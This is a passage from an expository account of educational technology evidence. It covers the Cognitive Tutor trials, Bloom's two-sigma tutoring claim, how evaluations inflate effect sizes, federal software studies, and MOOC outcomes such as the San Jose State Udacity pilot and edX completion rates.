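The trial covered 73 high schools and 74 middle schools in seven states. The researchers paired similar schools and randomly chose one of each pair to receive the course. According to What Works Clearinghouse's *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at Scale* (2026), teachers had four days of training, and classes were supposed to spend three days a week on group work and other lessons from the course materials and two days on the software. The other schools kept their existing algebra courses. Each school took part for two years, with different students each year.

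In the first year, the course made no detectable difference. Reich (2013), in *The Headlines Versus The Study in Blended Algebra Program*, reports an effect of −0.10 in high schools after adjusting for earlier scores and other differences, and zero in middle schools. In the second year, the effect in high schools was +0.21, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 58th. *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra One Implemented at Scale* (Institute of Education Sciences, 2007), the funder's account of the project, reports that the middle school estimate was similar that year but not statistically significant, possibly because fewer students took part.

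Random assignment had not fully balanced the groups. Before the course began, students in the Cognitive Tutor schools scored lower than students in the other schools, by 0.12 standard deviations in high schools and 0.33 in middle schools. The researchers found no evidence of a cause other than chance, and adjusted for the gaps. The adjustment is fairly safe for the high schools but less so for the middle schools, where the gap was larger than any effect the trial found.

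Carnegie Learning announced that the study confirmed that algebra learning "doubles". Reich explains that students typically gained about 0.21 standard deviations between the two tests, and high-school students using Cognitive Tutor gained about 0.21 more in the second year. The claim is therefore accurate for one of the four results, but it makes the effect sound bigger than it is because students ordinarily gained so little on this test.

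Reviewers disagree about the high-school results. Evidence for ESSA, a website that applies the evidence standards in a federal education law to school programs, rates the program "Strong" because of the second-year result. The What Works Clearinghouse called the findings indeterminate in 2016. The second-year result had a *p*-value of 0.04, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 4% of the time. Because the trial tested two groups of students, each with its own chance of a false positive, the Clearinghouse lowered its significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.025. In 2026 it again found no significant effect in either year.

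### Why the second year was better

Individual teachers' practice with the program does not seem to explain the change. Reich notes that some teachers in the second year were new to the program, and their students did as well as those of teachers with a year's experience. Schools might still have improved in ways that helped everyone, for example by sorting out their computer rooms.

More time on the software can't explain it either. *Mastery Learning in Practice* (Israni, Sales and Pane, 2018) reports that in the program's records from 18 high schools, median use fell from 33 hours in the first year to 24 in the second, and the median number of problems fell from 309 to 228.

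Students also followed the intended sequence less closely. Cognitive Tutor was supposed to move them on once they had mastered a section, but it also did so if they ran out of problems, and teachers could move them at any time. The share of sections that ended in mastery fell from 85% to 81%, while the share that ended early because a teacher moved the student on rose from 0.8% to 2.1%. In Texas, that second share rose from 3% to 14%. Some teachers moved slower students on to help them catch up, while others moved a whole class on together.

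Israni and colleagues estimate that moving students ahead before they reached mastery probably lowered their scores, though the effect varied widely between classrooms. Yet the program had its best results in a year when students used it less and teachers overrode it more. This casts doubt on mastery as the main reason for the gain, but it doesn't show that schools would do better by ignoring mastery.

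In another change, several schools, mainly in Texas, Michigan and Kentucky, asked for versions of the course that matched their state's standards and test dates. More students then reached topics such as equations with the unknown on both sides. A better fit with what schools had to teach could plausibly have raised scores despite the lower use. But schools chose whether to customise the course, so the effect of customising is hard to separate from other differences between them.

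Chance may also have contributed to the difference between the two years. The second-year estimate of 0.21, with a *p*-value of 0.04, has a margin of error of about 0.2 in either direction, and the first-year estimate was no more precise. The true effect could have been modestly positive in both years, with the first result too low and the second too high.

As in Pittsburgh, the trial tested a whole course. According to K-12 Dive, teachers using Cognitive Tutor reported more group work, and RAND could not tell whether the gain came from the software or from the program's overall structure. Pane warned in Education Week (2014) that it would be "a risky move" to apply the result to other courses that mix software with teaching.

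### The other trials

The What Works Clearinghouse found seven studies of Cognitive Tutor that met its standards. Their effect sizes range from clearly negative to clearly positive.

| Trial | Students | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra, Pittsburgh, Iowa test | 247 | +0.26 |
| Algebra, Pittsburgh, representations test | 117 | +0.71 |
| Algebra, Oklahoma | 255 | +0.38 |
| Algebra, Miami | 658 | +0.05 |
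| Algebra, Maui | 344 | −0.18 |
| Algebra, national study of education technology | 270 | −0.23 |
| Algebra, RAND high schools, year 1 | 5,328 | −0.06 |
| Algebra, RAND high schools, year 2 | 5,738 | +0.21 |
| Geometry, Baltimore County | 669 | −0.19 |

(The figure for RAND's first year differs from Reich's because the Clearinghouse calculated it from group averages.) The average across the five studies with an algebra test was 0.11. The largest effects came from Pittsburgh and Oklahoma, where people who had helped develop the tutor ran the trials. They may have supported schools better than an outside evaluator would, or the results may partly reflect chance in small studies.

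The geometry trial is the most worrying for the program, because its design dealt with several common problems. Each teacher taught one class with Cognitive Tutor and another with the school's usual course, so differences between teachers largely cancelled out. Students were randomly assigned to the classes. Those with Cognitive Tutor still scored significantly lower on the district's own final examination. A mismatch between the course and the exam is not a convincing explanation, because Carnegie Learning judged that its course thoroughly covered 80% of the multiple-choice questions. However, many students dropped out of the trial, and the teachers had only a few days' training in the new course, while they may have taught the usual one before.

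### Where the method reaches its limits

Carbonell had hoped to save authors from writing every reply, but with rule-based tutors, much of that work went into developing rules instead. Someone has to study how students solve each kind of problem, write rules for the correct steps and common mistakes, and check the rules against students' work. In 1993–94, PAT had six lessons but still had none on quadratic equations, which the course covered. Once the rules existed, teachers could add problems quite easily by typing in a description and an example solution. But rules for algebra are of little use for chemistry, so most of the work has to be repeated for each new subject.

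The method also requires problems in which a program can check whether a step is acceptable. It suits algebra, programming and formal logic well, but not an essay on the causes of a war, because nobody could list all the reasonable next sentences. The Pittsburgh course included both kinds of work. PAT could follow the algebra, but students also wrote reports and had to answer questions in complete sentences, and people had to judge that writing. At the end of each semester, their teachers met for an afternoon to agree on a marking scheme and grade the final tasks together.

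Some researchers tried to improve tutors by making them follow the student's reasoning even more closely. In the equation above, a step-level tutor waits for the student to write the next line, such as 3*x* + 12 = 27. A finer-grained tutor might first ask which terms the 3 multiplies and discuss the answer before the student writes anything. If more detailed help is better, students should learn more from the finer-grained tutor.

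A 2011 review by VanLehn, as reported by Kulik and Fletcher, covered 54 comparisons of students who used intelligent tutors with students who had no tutor. Tutors that helped at each step raised scores by an average of 0.76 standard deviations, while those that gave finer-grained help raised them by only 0.40, about the same as reviews usually report for ordinary computer-assisted instruction.

These averages don't support the expectation that breaking the reasoning down further would produce another large gain. This may be because a student who learns that a line is wrong can often work out why, so extra questions about the reasoning take time without adding much. But the averages don't prove that finer-grained help is worse. They come from studies with different subjects, students and tests, and a harder subject or a stricter test could have held back the newer programs.

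The same review found a median effect of 0.79 for human tutors, far below the 2.0 Bloom had claimed and almost equal to the figure for software that gave help at each step. If these averages are a fair guide, software had already come close to human tutors in the subjects where it could follow each step. Yet the average effect of Cognitive Tutor's algebra course in schools was only 0.11.

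## How evaluations come to report large gains

In his 1984 essay "The 2 Sigma Problem", Bloom claimed that a tutor could raise pupils' scores by two standard deviations, or sigmas. The experiments behind this claim were carefully designed and did produce gains of that size, but schools shouldn't expect gains that large.

### Two dissertations

Bloom relied on the dissertations of two of his doctoral students at the University of Chicago, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. Von Hippel (2024) read both for *Two-Sigma Tutoring*. Anania and Burke ran small three-week experiments in which they randomly assigned pupils to ordinary class teaching, mastery learning or a tutor. Fourth- and fifth-graders studied probability and eighth-graders studied cartography, topics chosen because they were new to the pupils.

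In mastery learning, a teacher teaches the whole class a unit and then gives a quiz. Pupils who score below a set mark get help with what they missed and take a second quiz with new questions. The mark was 80% in Anania's experiment and 90% in Burke's. The tutored pupils followed the same routine, but had all their lessons with a trained undergraduate instead of attending the class.

Kulik and Fletcher report that on the final test, the mastery group scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the ordinary classes and the tutored group 2.0 above them. (Von Hippel puts the mastery group's figure at 1.1.) Tutoring therefore added about 0.8 standard deviations to the gain from mastery learning. Neither experiment had a group with tutors but no second quizzes, so nobody knows what the tutors would have achieved by themselves.

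Bloom knew about the extra quizzes but wrote that "the need for corrective work under tutoring is very small." Anania's results contradict this. Her tutored pupils scored 11 percentage points higher on the second quiz than on the first in week one, 20 points higher in week two and 30 in week three. According to Burke, the quizzes and corrections also gave tutored pupils about an hour more teaching a week than the ordinary classes had. Unlike the class teachers, the tutors were trained in how to correct mistakes and ask leading questions.

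Von Hippel estimates that two standard deviations on a broad test is roughly what students learn in five years of middle or high school. The eighth-graders' gain over three weeks did not amount to five years' worth of geography, because they started with almost no knowledge of one topic and the test covered only that topic.

Bloom's essay hid most of this. Its well-known graph of three bell curves was a freehand illustration, not a plot of actual scores. Its table of teaching methods, which Bloom said he had adapted from one by Herbert Walberg, put tutoring at the top with 2.00. Walberg's figure for tutoring was 0.40, which Bloom kept further down under the narrower label "peer and cross-age remedial tutoring". Bloom left out Walberg's figures for computer-assisted instruction (0.24) and programmed instruction (−0.03).

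No More Marking's *Bloom's famous 2 sigma tutoring paper is incredibly misleading* blames Bloom's paper for bad policy and wasted billions. Von Hippel is less critical, at least of Bloom's two students, whose results he calls real and remarkable. The mistake was to describe the effect of a whole package of interventions, measured on a narrow test, as the effect of tutoring.

### What human tutors usually achieve

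Kulik and Fletcher list five reviews of human tutoring, with average effects from 0.30 to 0.79 and a median of 0.40. The highest figure is VanLehn's, which comes from only ten studies, including Anania's. Without Anania's study, his median falls to 0.68. A 1982 review by Peter Cohen, James Kulik and Chen-Lin Kulik covered 65 studies, and only one of them, with 32 students, found an effect of two standard deviations.

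Andre Nickow, Philip Oreopoulos and Vincent Quan reviewed 96 randomised trials in 2020 and found no effect that large in any of them; the average was 0.37. According to EdCentral, the published version, *The Promise of Tutoring for PreK–12 Learning* (2024), counted only tests that neither the researchers nor the program's developers had written. Loeb and Robinson, in *Tutoring*, cite an average of about 0.29.

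Even that may be too high for a large program. *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (Kraft, Schueler and Falken, 2024) found that effects were only a third to a half of the overall average in the studies that most resembled the programs American districts run. According to CommonWealth Beacon's *Tutoring effectiveness decreases as programs grow in size*, when Nashville offered tutoring to nearly 7,000 students, reading scores rose modestly and mathematics scores did not rise. The Hechinger Report notes that many of the earlier studies had fewer than 50 students.

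The amount of tutoring also matters. Von Hippel compares two programs in Chicago. In one, private companies tutored pupils for about half an hour a week, and scores rose by 0.06 standard deviations. In the other, run by Saga Education, each tutor worked with two pupils at a time for 45 minutes a day, and mathematics scores rose by 0.16 to 0.37 standard deviations. Saga's tutoring cost $3,500 to $4,300 per pupil per year. Von Hippel thinks a good, intensive program typically raises scores on a broad test by a third of a standard deviation, and that a machine would be a triumph if it could do the same cheaply for large numbers of pupils.

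### How two sigmas became the target

Bloom thought a tutor for every child would cost too much for most societies, so he asked for cheaper methods that worked as well. People who built machines took this as an invitation. Albert Corbett claimed in 2001 that cognitive tutors were "solving the two sigma problem". *Personalization and the 2 Sigma Problem* (VanderVeen, 2014) used Bloom's figure to introduce the case for personalised learning. In 2023 Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, showed Bloom's hand-drawn curves in a talk called "The Two Sigma Solution", which promoted a tutor based on a language model.

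The 2.0 target has done some harm. It makes a program that raises scores by 0.3 look like a failure, though such a program would match a good human tutor and beat most things schools try. Von Hippel cites a review by Matthew Kraft in which most educational programs had effects of 0.1 or less. The target also draws attention to the tutoring in Anania's and Burke's experiments, though more than half of the gain came from quizzes, corrections and second attempts, which are much easier to automate than a tutor's conversation.

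### A test that fits the program

The same learning can produce very different effect sizes on different tests. In an invented example, a program teaches map-reading for three weeks. On a 40-question test of map-reading, its pupils average eight more correct answers than the control group, a lead of 20 percentage points. Hardly anyone knew the topic before, so scores are close together, with a standard deviation of 4, and the effect size is 8/4, or 2.0. The pupils then take a 60-question geography examination that has three questions on maps. If they have the same 20-point lead on those three, they average 0.6 more correct answers. The standard deviation on this examination is 10, because scores reflect years of differences between pupils, so the effect size is 0.6/10, or 0.06.

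Reviews of very different teaching methods show a gap in this direction. The figures below come from Kulik and Fletcher, except those for human tutoring, which von Hippel takes from the 1982 review. Reciprocal teaching is a method for improving reading comprehension.

| Method | Tests written for the study | Standardised tests |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent tutoring systems | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| Cognitive Tutor alone (medians) | 0.86 | 0.16 |
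| Human tutoring | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| Reciprocal teaching | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| Mastery learning | 0.57 | 0.29 |

In 1987 the psychologist Robert Slavin judged mastery learning, the method that accounted for most of Bloom's two sigmas, more harshly. He reviewed school programs that taught whole groups and lasted at least four weeks, and found essentially no gain on standardised tests. The gains on tests written by the experimenters were moderate, with little evidence that they lasted.

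The averages in the table could mislead if the studies with standardised tests differed in other ways, such as having worse-run programs. Studies that gave the same pupils both kinds of test avoid this problem. In two evaluations of Cognitive Tutor's pre-algebra course, Corbett found effects of 0.71 and 0.28 on problem-solving tests written for the study, but 0.18 and 0.13 on multiple-choice questions from official assessments.

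The choice of test also explains some of the disagreement between reviewers. In a review of intelligent tutors for school mathematics, Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper found an average effect of about 0.05. Kulik and Fletcher got 0.40, and they criticise the other review for including ordinary drill software and badly matched groups. But in the eight Kulik and Fletcher studies that used only standardised tests, the average was 0.10, close to the other review's figure.

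### What the comparison group did

A developer can honestly report a large gain by comparing tutoring software with no instruction. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper (2013) reviewed 39 studies of 22 types of tutoring software in higher education in *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of intelligent tutoring systems*. Students who used the software scored 0.86 standard deviations above students who had no instruction, 0.37 above students in conventional classes and 0.25 below students with a human tutor.

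A demanding comparison can also make a program look weak. In six reports that Kulik and Fletcher set apart from their main review, the control students read text taken from the software's explanations or watched recordings of other students' sessions. The median effect was 0.24. This kind of trial compares answering the program's questions with reading the same material. A school choosing between software and its usual lessons needs a trial that compares those two.

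These six reports all tested tutors that broke each step into smaller questions, and they help explain why such tutors seemed to work less well than simpler ones in VanLehn's review. Kulik and Fletcher say that VanLehn included studies like these in his average. When they counted only comparisons with conventional teaching, the finer-grained tutors averaged 0.63 and the simpler ones 0.60. The smaller questions still brought no clear benefit, but they no longer appear to have made tutoring less effective.

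### Short trials

A new machine can hold pupils' attention for a few weeks just because it is new. Short trials also tend to end with a test on material that pupils studied only days before, so they have had little time to forget it. Pressey's students did well under those conditions but remembered almost nothing a week later.

Both effects are plausible, but there is less evidence that they inflate results than there is about tests. In Kulik and Fletcher's review, the average effect size was 0.64 in evaluations of up to seven weeks and 0.54 in longer ones. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper also found somewhat larger effects in school mathematics when trials lasted less than a year.

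Newness can also lower scores. At the US Naval Academy, the physics tutor Andes raised examination scores by 0.21 in its first year, when it had bugs and relatively few problems. After its designers fixed the bugs and added problems, the average gain was 0.57. In a one-hour trial of a programming tutor in Hamburg, students on the first day waited up to a minute for each reply, and the effect was 0.01. On the second day, when the delays were gone, the effect was 0.31. A short trial may therefore take place when a program is most exciting to students or when it is least reliable, and it takes a longer trial to find out which.

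### Small trials and the people who run them

Smaller evaluations tend to report larger effects. Kulik and Fletcher found an average effect size of 0.78 in studies with up to 80 participants, 0.53 in those with 81 to 250, and 0.30 in those with more than 250.

Part of the reason may be that small trials without significant results go unpublished. In a trial with 12 students in each group, a difference has to reach about 0.85 standard deviations to be statistically significant. Suppose the true effect is 0.3. If journals mostly publish significant results, nearly all published trials of this size will report an effect of 0.85 or more, almost three times the true one. The published studies that Kulik and Fletcher reviewed had an average effect of 0.67 and the unpublished ones 0.46, which fits this explanation, although a gap that size could be due to chance.

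But small trials also tended to use local tests, written for the study, while large ones used standardised tests. Among the 38 studies with local tests, Kulik and Fletcher found no significant relationship between a study's size and its result. They found none among the nine with standardised tests either, though nine studies are too few to show much. The type of test therefore probably accounts for most of the difference in results between small and large trials.

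Developers often run the small trials, and they know how to get the best from their own programs. They also decide which results to emphasise. Corbett, Koedinger and Anderson published an average gain of 1.0 for cognitive tutors, but this left out the Pittsburgh trial's standardised tests and, from the 1993 study, the classes of two teachers new to such software. Those teachers' students did worse than the control group by 0.23, while the experienced teacher's students gained 0.96. Kulik and Fletcher included all the results and put the gains from the three sources at about 1.0, 0.68 and 0.35, an average of 0.68. The 1.0 average is a fair estimate of what the tutors could do in good conditions on the skills they were built to teach, but not a forecast of what a school would see.

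### The federal software study

The US Congress asked for a more neutral test in the No Child Left Behind Act, the main federal schools law of the 2000s. *Effectiveness of Reading and Mathematics Software Products* (Dynarski, Agodini and colleagues, 2007) describes how the Department of Education invited developers to submit products and chose 16 of the 160 submissions. The department preferred products with some earlier evidence of success, knowing that this might tilt the results in their favour. Twelve of the 16 had won or been nominated for awards.

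The trial ran in 2004–05 with 439 teachers and 9,424 students in 132 schools, most of them poorer than average. The teachers had volunteered, and the researchers randomly chose which of them in each school would get the software. The others taught as usual, and some used software of their own. Vendors trained the teachers who got the software and gave them technical help, as they would for any customer.

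| Subject | Score with the software | Score without it | Average use in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-grade reading | 50.2 | 49.5 | about 30 hours |
| Fourth-grade reading | 42.1 | 41.7 | 7 hours for one product, 20 for another |
| Sixth-grade mathematics | 52.2 | 50.8 | about 17 hours |
| Algebra | 37.3% | 38.1% | about 15 hours |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The first three rows use a scale with a national average of 50 and a standard deviation of about 21, so the effects are roughly 0.03, 0.02 and 0.07 standard deviations.

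The teachers were new to the software, so the researchers continued for a second year to see whether experience would help. *Effectiveness of Reading and Mathematics Software Products* (Campuzano, Dynarski and colleagues, 2009) followed 115 teachers who stayed in the study. Algebra results improved significantly, sixth-grade results got significantly worse, and reading results did not change significantly.

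The second report also gave results for ten individual products, including Cognitive Tutor. Only LeapTrack, a fourth-grade reading program, had a significant positive effect, of about 0.09 standard deviations. Even if all ten products had no effect, there would be about a one in five chance of at least one such result. The estimates for the other reading products were less precise, but none had a margin of error extending much above a quarter of a standard deviation. The study's results for reading software are therefore consistent with a small benefit on standardised tests, but not with one as large as 0.66.

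### What a standardised test can miss

Kulik and Fletcher reply that results like these may reflect the test more than the software. In the map-reading example, a researcher who gave only the geography examination would conclude that the program had failed, even though its pupils had learned to read maps.

This is a serious objection to relying on standardised tests alone, but it does not account for the federal study's findings. The first-grade products taught children to recognise letters, sounds and words, and the researchers tested those skills with a short one-to-one test of word reading and a longer written test. The effects on the two tests and their subtests ranged from −0.01 to 0.06. In algebra, the researchers used an end-of-course examination that covered the subject the students were studying.

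Low use is at least as good an explanation. Students spent only about a tenth of their reading or mathematics lessons on the software, so even a good program had little time to make a difference. In fourth grade, effects were larger where teachers reported more use, although those teachers may have differed in other ways. The study also provides little evidence about tutors that follow a student's reasoning, because most of the mathematics products could mark answers but not the steps leading to them.

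Kulik and Fletcher recommend giving both kinds of test. The local test shows whether pupils learned what the program taught, and the standardised one shows whether they improved or declined in the skills that schools have to report. An outside examiner who hasn't seen the program's exercises could also write a test of the skills it teaches. This would be fair to the developer and still identify pupils who had learned only to answer questions in a familiar form.

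### Checking a large figure

The largest effect in Kulik and Fletcher's review is 3.18, well above even Bloom's claim. It comes from an evaluation of the Digital Tutor. DARPA, an American defence research agency, sponsored the tutor to train US Navy computer technicians. The questions in this table apply to any claimed gain.

| Question | The Digital Tutor |
|---|---|
| Who wrote the test, and what did it cover? | Third parties wrote it for this training. It included a four-hour written paper, an oral examination and real requests for technical help. |
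| What did the comparison group do? | They took the Navy's usual classroom course, which lasted 35 weeks. |
| How long did the program last? | 16 weeks |
| How many people took part? | 24, with 12 in each group |
| Who ran the evaluation? | Fletcher, who is also co-author of the review, and a colleague |
| Which standard deviation did they divide by? | The control group's. The two groups' scores had different spreads, so combining them would change the result. |

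The estimate of 3.18 is very imprecise because there were so few sailors. A rough calculation gives a margin of error of about 1.2 in either direction, which still leaves an effect of 2.0 at the low end. An earlier evaluation, with 40 sailors, found an effect of 1.97. The classroom group also had an advantage, with more than twice as long to learn. Although the test matched the course, it also matched the job, and an employer training technicians has little use for a broader test.

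The Digital Tutor seems to have worked extremely well for the Navy. But the gain it reported is a poor guide to how much software would help a ninth-grade algebra class, where students use a program for a few hours a month and take an external exam covering the whole year's work.

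## Lectures at almost no cost per student: massive open online courses

Intelligent tutors needed a new set of rules for almost every subject. The people who launched massive open online courses, or MOOCs, in 2011 and 2012 mostly did not try to solve that problem. They put university courses on the web, in any subject a professor could lecture on, and let anyone enroll.

### How the courses worked

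A professor recorded the course as a series of short videos, a format Khan Academy had already made popular, with exercises in between. Software marked the exercises, which asked students to choose an answer, enter a number or write a short computer program. It couldn't mark essays reliably, so some courses had students mark each other's. Typically, each student scored a few classmates' essays against a list of criteria, and the software combined the scores into a grade. Students asked questions on a forum, where they mostly had to rely on one another because a professor can't answer tens of thousands of people.

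Most of these courses offered less help than the tutors of the 1990s. They marked answers but gave no help during a problem, so in VanLehn's terms they had no inner loop. They barely had an outer loop either, because everyone got the same lessons in the same order. Suppes's drill program had adjusted the difficulty each day. In one algebra course, the software reported only that there was an error, and a couple of students asked to be told which of their answers was wrong. Pressey's machine had shown students this in 1924.

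The attraction of MOOCs was their low cost per student. Georgia Tech's first online master's courses cost about $300,000 each to produce (Goodman, Melkers and Pallais, 2018, *Can Online Delivery Increase Access to Education?*). At that price, a course costs $3,000 per student with 100 students and $3 with 100,000. Each additional student costs almost nothing as long as nobody has to mark their work or answer their questions. Skinner's programs and PLATO had also needed many students to become cheap, but PLATO had to supply terminals, while MOOC students used their own computers.

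### What the founders promised

In late 2011 Stanford opened three classes to anyone with a web connection. Sebastian Thrun, who had overseen Google's self-driving cars, taught the one on artificial intelligence and soon afterwards co-founded the company Udacity to offer more. In the spring of 2012 he told Wired magazine that in 50 years only ten institutions in the world would deliver higher education, and that Udacity could be one of them. He also imagined job applicants boasting of their Udacity degrees within ten years (quoted in Hack Education, 2013). In June he told Forbes that it was "pretty obvious that degrees will go away" (Continuing Ed Update, 2012).

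Past Speaks' *Fifty years from now, there will be only ten institutions* (2012) suggests that the first forecast rested on the idea that nobody would pay to attend a local university of variable quality if the best universities gave their courses away. This assumes that students pay mainly for lectures, but they also pay for marking, advice, deadlines and a qualification that employers recognise, none of which free videos replace.

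Others were nearly as confident. MIT Technology Review ran an article headlined "The Most Important Education Technology in 200 Years". Daphne Koller, a co-founder of Coursera, another MOOC company, called its plan a "blue ocean strategy", a business term for finding new customers instead of fighting over existing ones. Coursera would reach people without access to a good university and earn money from those who chose to buy a certificate.

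In April 2013 Thrun made a more specific case, saying that 470,000 Californians were on waiting lists for community colleges and were eager to pay for education (Corcoran 2013, *Udacity's Sebastian Thrun On the Future of Education*). By then, Udacity was trying to teach some students whom colleges had served badly.

### The San Jose State pilot

In January 2013 San Jose State University (2013) announced that it would offer Udacity courses for credit to its own students and to outsiders. The first three were remedial algebra, college algebra and elementary statistics, and each cost $150. Students got more human help than in a normal MOOC, including from Udacity staff who answered questions by online chat.

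*Preliminary Summary SJSU+ Augmented Online Learning Environment Pilot Project* (Firmin, Schiorring and colleagues, 2013), the official evaluation, covers 213 students who finished the spring courses. Of these, 98 were the university's own students, and those among them taking remedial algebra had all failed it before. The other 115 came from outside the university, including 44 from a high school where 79% of pupils were economically disadvantaged. The table gives pass rates among students who finished.

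| Course | University's students, online | Outsiders, online | Campus classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remedial algebra | 30% | 16% | 34% to 54% (students retaking it, 2004–09) |
| College algebra | 50% | 17% | 76% (spring 2013) |
| Statistics | 54% | 47% | 75% (spring 2013) |

The online students did worse in every comparison, though the university had not randomly assigned students to the two formats. The remedial comparison is fairer than it looks, because both groups were retaking the course, but the campus classes took place at least four years earlier. In college algebra, only 16 of the university's own students finished the online version, and the campus pass rate had been as low as 52% in 2010. The statistics result is more solid, because the campus pass rate had stayed between 71% and 80% for three years.

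Firmin and colleagues found that effort predicted success better than age, sex, family income or anything else they measured. Of the students who submitted fewer problem sets than the median, 10% passed, compared with 56% of the rest. Students who understand the material find it easier to keep going, so this doesn't prove that submitting more problem sets would have helped the first group pass.

Some obstacles were practical and had little to do with motivation. Many of the high-school students had no computer at home, and at first they studied together without an instructor in the room. Students had to use two websites and were unsure which one to check for what. One missed an examination because the email about registering went to a spam folder. Many didn't know they could get help by chat, and early in the term five students accounted for about half of the words exchanged with support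 staff.

The university suspended the courses in July, after more than half the students had failed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Jose State will suspend online courses offered with Udacity* (2013). The summer results, which arrived later, were much better. Between spring and summer, the pass rate rose from 50.5% to 83% in statistics and from 25.4% to 72.6% in college algebra, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pass rates up for online classes at San Jose State* (2013). In remedial algebra, it rose only from 24% to nearly 30%.

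Two changes make these figures hard to compare with the spring ones. The summer students were largely better prepared, according to a Chronicle of Higher Education report that Picciano quotes. Waters (2013) explains in *SJSU MOOC Study Reveals Achievement Gains but Low Retention Rates* that the university had also made it easier to drop out, and that the share of students who stayed fell from 83% to 60%. Struggling students who would have failed in spring could leave in summer without counting as failures.

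A rough correction is to count passes as a share of everyone who started. Assuming each course kept students at the overall rate, the share who passed rose from about 42% to 50% in statistics and from 21% to 44% in college algebra, but fell from 20% to 18% in remedial algebra. The courses may well have improved over the summer, but the remedial students, who most needed a better alternative, seem to have gained nothing.

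In November 2013 Thrun told Fast Company magazine that Udacity had "a lousy product". He said the San Jose State students had faced many difficulties in their lives and that online courses were not a good fit for them.

### How many people finished

Harvard and MIT founded the edX platform together, put their courses on it, and let researchers use the records. In *The MOOC Pivot*, Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente (2019) analysed 261 courses with 12.67 million registrations from the start of the project to May 2018. In an average course, 52% of those who registered never opened it.

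Supporters of MOOCs reasonably objected to figures like this, because registering is free, takes a minute and commits nobody to anything. Someone who signs up for a course on Roman architecture, watches two lectures and learns what they wanted to know should not count as a dropout in the way a college student would. A fairer completion rate would include only people who meant to finish. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente also give that rate, using a survey at the start of each course, and the rate for people who paid for the chance to earn a certificate.

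| Year | Everyone who opened the course | Those who said they meant to finish | Those who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | 5.0% | 11.5% | 44% |
| 2014–15 | 5.9% | 17.7% | 50% |
| 2015–16 | 4.1% | 16.4% | 50% |
| 2016–17 | 4.0% | 16.1% | 56% |
| 2017–18 | 3.1% | 15.4% | 46% |

The reply is partly right, because completion among people who meant to finish was three to five times the overall rate in most years. But about five in six of them still didn't finish, and they were probably keener than average, since they had bothered to answer a survey. About half of those who paid didn't finish either. Paying may have encouraged some people to continue, but people who already expected to finish were also more likely to pay.

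In the counts behind the table, people who hadn't paid accounted for 95% of completions in 2013–14 but only 30% in 2017–18. Over the same period, the completion rate for people taking the courses free, which was the original idea, fell from 4.7% to 1.0%.

If each of the 261 courses had cost $300,000, as Georgia Tech's did, the total would come to about $6 per registration but about $250 per completion. The cost per completion is still low for a university course, but it is not close to zero.

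Most learners did not return the following year. Of those who first registered in 2012–13, 38% registered for another course the next year. The share fell with every new group, to about 10% of those who started in 2016–17. (The article's text gives 7%, but its table of counts gives 10%.) A company that hoped to sell certificates to a growing population of lifelong learners had to find new customers almost every year. After 2015–16, the number of new learners fell by half.

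### Prompts to keep going

Students who want to finish a course but don't might benefit from a low-cost reminder of their intentions. In *Planning Prompts Increase and Forecast Course Completion in Massive Open Online Courses*, Yeomans and Reich (2017) found that asking students to write down a plan raised completion in three courses, by as much as 29% among committed students who were fluent in English.

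Yeomans and Reich then helped to run a much larger trial, reported in *Scaling up behavioral science interventions in online education* (Kizilcec, Reich and colleagues, 2020). It covered 247 courses from Harvard, MIT and Stanford over two and a half years, with about 269,000 registered students. During a pre-course survey, the researchers randomly assigned students to one of five short activities or to none. In some activities, students planned when to study. In another, they chose someone to hold them to account, and in another they wrote about how finishing the course would reflect their values. The researchers published their predictions in advance and expected medium-to-large effects.

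None of the five significantly improved overall completion, according to Harvard Gazette's *Another disappointment for MOOCs* (2020). The planning activities made students more active for the first few weeks, but the effect faded. Writing about values raised completion by almost 3% among students from less-developed countries, but only in courses where those students had been finishing much less often than others. In some courses without such a gap, it had the opposite effect. The researchers also used machine learning to choose an activity for each student, based on the first year's results, but this worked no better than choosing at random or doing nothing.

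Kizilcec and colleagues concluded that such methods can be about a tenth as effective, on average, when they move from a handful of courses to many. The early studies were randomised, so they were not simply comparing keen students with others. Their results were more likely better because the prompts suited the particular courses and students in those trials, or because the researchers noticed methods that had done well partly by chance. Even if the 29% gain had held for everyone who meant to finish in 2017–18, their completion rate would have risen only from about 15% to 20%.

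### Who benefited

MOOCs reached people all over the world, but mostly those who already had other opportunities. In 2017–18, countries in the top group of the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines health, education and living standards, accounted for 56% of the Harvard and MIT registrations and 69% of the certificates. Countries in the lowest group accounted for 3% of the registrations and 1.4% of the certificates (298).

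By Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente's counts, the world's most affluent countries provided 62% of the growth in MOOC registrations between 2012–13 and 2015–16, and 75% of the growth in certificates. These shares are too low to support their statement that the growth came almost entirely from those countries. Registrations from other countries grew by nearly a million, although these led to relatively few certificates.

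Evidence from ordinary online courses suggests that the poor results at San Jose State were not only due to the courses being new. Firmin and colleagues cite a study by Di Xu and Shanna Jaggars of 500,000 enrolments in Washington State, in which students in general did worse online than in person. The difference was larger for men, younger students, black students and those with weaker academic skills. Goodman and colleagues reviewed the research and found much the same, though in some settings students did equally well in both formats. Students who can already organise their own work lose less when nobody checks whether they are keeping up.

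### The turn to paid degrees and job training

The companies shifted their products toward the people who finished and paid. By 2015 Udacity was selling short job-training programs called "nanodegrees". MIT Technology Review's *Uber for Education* (2015) describes one in programming for Android phones that took six to nine months, cost students $200 a month and had $4 million in backing from Google. In 2018 edX began charging for some material that had been free, and that October it became the last major provider to announce full master's degrees. Reich told EdSurge (2019) that it is hard to build a business on courses because people naturally stop taking them at certain points.

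The new degrees were cheaper than most. An online MBA from the University of Illinois cost about $22,000, a third of the price of the classroom version. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente attribute such savings mainly to bigger classes, less contact with instructors and more automatic marking. Universities had already been selling online master's degrees for two decades with the help of specialised companies, so the MOOC providers, which had set out to find new customers, were now competing for the customers these companies already had.

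### Georgia Tech's master's degree

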